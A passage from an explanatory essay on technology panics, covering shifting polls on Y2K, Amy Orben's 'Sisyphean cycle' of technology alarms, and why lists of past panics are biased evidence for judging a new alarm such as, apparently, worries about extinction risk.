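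Public memory of Y2K has changed more than the evidence about it. CBS News' *Americans OK With Y2K* reported that on January 2, 2000, 63 percent of Americans credited the repairs for the quiet outcome, while 32 percent said the problems had not been serious to begin with. In January 2024, 68 percent of adults aged 30 and over told YouGov that Y2K was an exaggerated problem that had wasted time and resources, while 14 percent called it a serious problem that people had managed effectively. The second question was worded more harshly and some respondents had been small children in 1999, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole reversal. YouGov's respondents also remembered themselves as calmer than others, with 32 percent saying they had been concerned and 72 percent saying most other people had been.

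### Do technology panics follow a cycle?

The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, argued that society keeps repeating the same alarm about new technologies, from novels and radio to smartphones. The name comes from Sisyphus, whom the gods in Greek myth condemned to push a boulder uphill forever. In Orben's cycle, people become worried about a new technology, usually because of its effect on children, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory to build on, so they start again with basic questions. Before they can answer them, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

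In Orben's cycle, unlike Downs's, people move on before anyone learns whether there is a problem to solve. Automation fits her pattern fairly well, because people have worried about it again with each generation of machines. Recombinant DNA does not, because scientists answered the main safety question within a few years, and their answer calmed Congress.

People who think the current alarm is overblown often point to such histories. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, introduced its 2020 podcast *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* by recalling that people had once blamed books, bicycles and video games for society's ills. But Orben does not conclude that the fears are baseless. In a later paper described by the University of Cambridge, Orben and a colleague complained that research on digital harms is too slow to let governments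 hold technology companies to account.

Lists of past panics are also poor evidence about a new alarm, because people compile them from fears that proved unfounded. Suppose people raised 20 alarms about technology in a century, and 8 of them were right. A list of panics would draw only on the other 12, since nobody calls a justified warning a panic. Every alarm on the list would be false, although only 60 percent of all the alarms were. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, decades before governments removed it, and chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Neither warning belongs on a list of panics, because both were right.

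Advocates of regulation can make the opposite mistake by listing only lead, asbestos and tobacco. A fair count would include every serious alarm raised in a given period, regardless of how it turned out. Even that count could not show how often warnings of extinction are right, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Cases like Y2K would also be hard to classify, since Quiggin considers it a false alarm and the Senate committee considers it a disaster averted.
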